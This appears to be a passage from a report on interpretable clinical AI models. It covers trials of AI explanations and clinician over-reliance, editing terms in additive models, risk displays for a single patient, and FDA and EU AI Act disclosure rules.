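An explanation could protect patients if it let clinicians see that a model was relying on the wrong things. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized trial. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw the model's predictions with explanations, and the rest saw predictions alone.

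Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it when they used a deliberately biased model without explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how explanations showed the biased model responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Adding these explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

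That trial used heat maps on X-rays. A readable network offers something closer to a list of the most important predictors, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested a simple version of such a list. 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions considerably, but adding the list of predictors had no further effect. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also didn't correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital therefore can't find out how an explanation affects its staff's decisions by asking whether they like it.

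*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarizes another experiment, in which explanations helped little when the AI's predictions were correct. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when explanations were added. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Some trials are more favourable, but they may not have included wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right. When the AI is always right, anything that makes clinicians trust it more will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that would make them follow bad advice.

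None of these four experiments tested the curves or odds ratios of an interpretable network. Such a network might do better, because its explanations are exact and a reviewer can study them in advance. But in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who could see the problem mostly failed to act on it, and exact explanations might not fix that. It is safer for a hospital to look for errors before the model is put into use, when reviewers have more time than a clinician on a ward.

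### Letting clinicians delete or edit a term

Reviewers who distrust a curve in an additive model can remove it without changing the rest of the model. This is an advantage over an ordinary network, but the effect of removing a curve depends on why it was wrong.

Bad data sometimes causes a curve to look wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues found 157 implausible measurements in their records by studying the curves. Correcting the data and retraining is then better than deleting the whole curve, which would also discard what the model learned from valid measurements.

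The asthma case is harder. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk for asthma patients from 5% to 10%, the same as for everyone else. This is an improvement because they no longer appear safer than other patients, but 10% is still half their real risk without intensive care. Setting the term to its correct value, an odds ratio of 2.25, would require evidence from outside the dataset.

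Related predictors can also carry the deleted effect. Suppose the records include inhaler prescriptions, and 90% of asthma patients have one, while nobody else does. There are two ways to delete asthma:

- **Delete the term and keep the other coefficients.** If the trained model had split the effect evenly between asthma and inhalers, each has an odds ratio of 0.69. The inhaler's 0.69 stays in the model, so most asthma patients still get a lower risk than other patients.
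- **Delete the predictor and retrain.** The model learns an odds ratio of almost exactly 0.47 for inhalers, the same as asthma had before. Most asthma patients get the original prediction back, and the word "asthma" no longer appears in the model to warn anyone.

Hegselmann and colleagues saw how this could arise in their own model, which contained both the total Glasgow Coma Scale score and the separate scores that make it up. Each score had its own curve, but readers had to interpret the curves as a group. Reviewers should keep or delete such a group as a whole. After any deletion, they should not only look at the remaining curves but also compare the predictions for the affected patients, here those with asthma, before and after the change.

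Old data can't show whether the edit was right. Asthma patients in those data had a 5% risk, so the original model is better calibrated for them than the edited one. The hospital has to justify the edit by the decision it wants the model to support. If nobody can supply a credible value for the asthma term, it may be better not to show predictions for asthma patients.

Since the twelve doctors in Münster could not agree on what to exclude, one clinician shouldn't edit a model alone. A panel could agree on its criteria before it sees the curves. For example, it could decide to remove a term only if it can name a treatment policy or coding practice that explains the pattern. The panel should record the reason for each edit with the new version of the model, and the builder should then repeat the validation.

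### A display for one patient

The example below uses the opioid model for a patient with baseline odds of 0.12, an odds ratio of 1.31 per point of pain, and a pain score of 5. The intervals are invented because INNER doesn't provide any.

| Part of the display | Wording |
|---|---|
| Risk | Of 100 patients with these characteristics, the model predicts that 32 use opioids before surgery and 68 do not. |
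| Uncertainty | The number who use opioids could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 43. |
| Comparison | With a pain score of 6 instead of 5, and everything else the same, the model predicts 38 in 100. That is 6 percentage points more (95% interval 3 to 9). |
| Population | The model learned from surgical patients at the University of Michigan. We have not yet tested it on our own patients. |
| Limits | The comparison is between different patients. It does not show what would happen if we treated this patient's pain. |

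The difference between the two predicted risks needs its own interval, because the predictions share most of their error. The risk at a pain score of 6 might have an interval of 27 to 50, which overlaps heavily with the other prediction's interval of 22 to 43. A clinician comparing the two by eye could wrongly conclude that the model gives no evidence of a difference.

If the builder can't calculate intervals, the display should show that they are unavailable. A useful substitute is the model's record in similar patients, for instance that 35% of the last 200 local patients with predicted risks of around 32% turned out to use opioids. The display should also mark any value that the software filled in, because a prediction based on an average pain score is less informative than one based on the patient's own score.

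Showing one fixed comparison is safer than providing a slider. If users could change the pain score and watch the risk fall, they would probably discount the warning in the last row. The odds ratios and curves can go on a separate page for the people who review the model.

Compare these two sentences:

- **Misleading:** "Each extra point of pain makes this patient 31% more likely to take opioids, so better pain control should reduce use."
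- **Correct:** "Among patients who are otherwise alike, the model predicts opioid use in 32% of those with a pain score of 5 and 38% of those with a score of 6. It cannot tell us whether pain control would reduce use."

The misleading sentence presents the increase in odds as the increase in risk, but the relative increase in risk is only about 19%. It also presents a comparison between patients as a prediction of what treating one of them would do.

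No experiment described here tested this exact display, so a hospital should test it with its own clinicians first. The test should include cases where the model is badly wrong and measure clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions of the display.

### What the rules require users to be told

In the United States, the duty to inform users depends largely on whether the software is legally a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on the exemption. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals and support their judgment without replacing it. It must work from medical information and not analyse images or certain signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

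A transcript of the guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out what the FDA recommends telling users to meet that last condition:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of the method, the development data and the validation results, so that users can judge whether these apply to their own patients
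- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

These are recommendations, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. The FDA doesn't ask for coefficients or odds ratios, so an opaque network could qualify. But a readable network makes it easier to show how the model's logic applied to a particular patient, which the FDA says helps users. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the disclosures in the 2022 version of the guidance had seemed "virtually impossible to meet".

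A readable model is still regulated as a device if the decision is urgent, because the FDA considers that professionals then lack the time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said where "time-critical" begins. Networks that analyse scans and software that gives recommendations to patients are also devices.

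The exemption depends on the idea that a professional with the right information won't rely mainly on the software. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues is a reason to doubt that. The FDA also warns that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, and says some developers may need to test their software with users.

A separate 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including how they trained and validated them. The health department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025, so hospitals should check whether it still applies and ask for the information either way. The rules for models that hospitals build themselves may also change. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants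 Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use.

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under device law. This covers most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, as well as its performance for specific groups where appropriate. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it.

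These duties do not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The original start date was August 2027 for medical devices and August 2026 for emergency triage systems, which are on a separate list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so developers of triage systems need to check the current one. EU device law already requires instructions that cover a device's purpose, performance and risks. Under Article 13, the information goes to the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital, which then has to decide how much of it to show clinicians.
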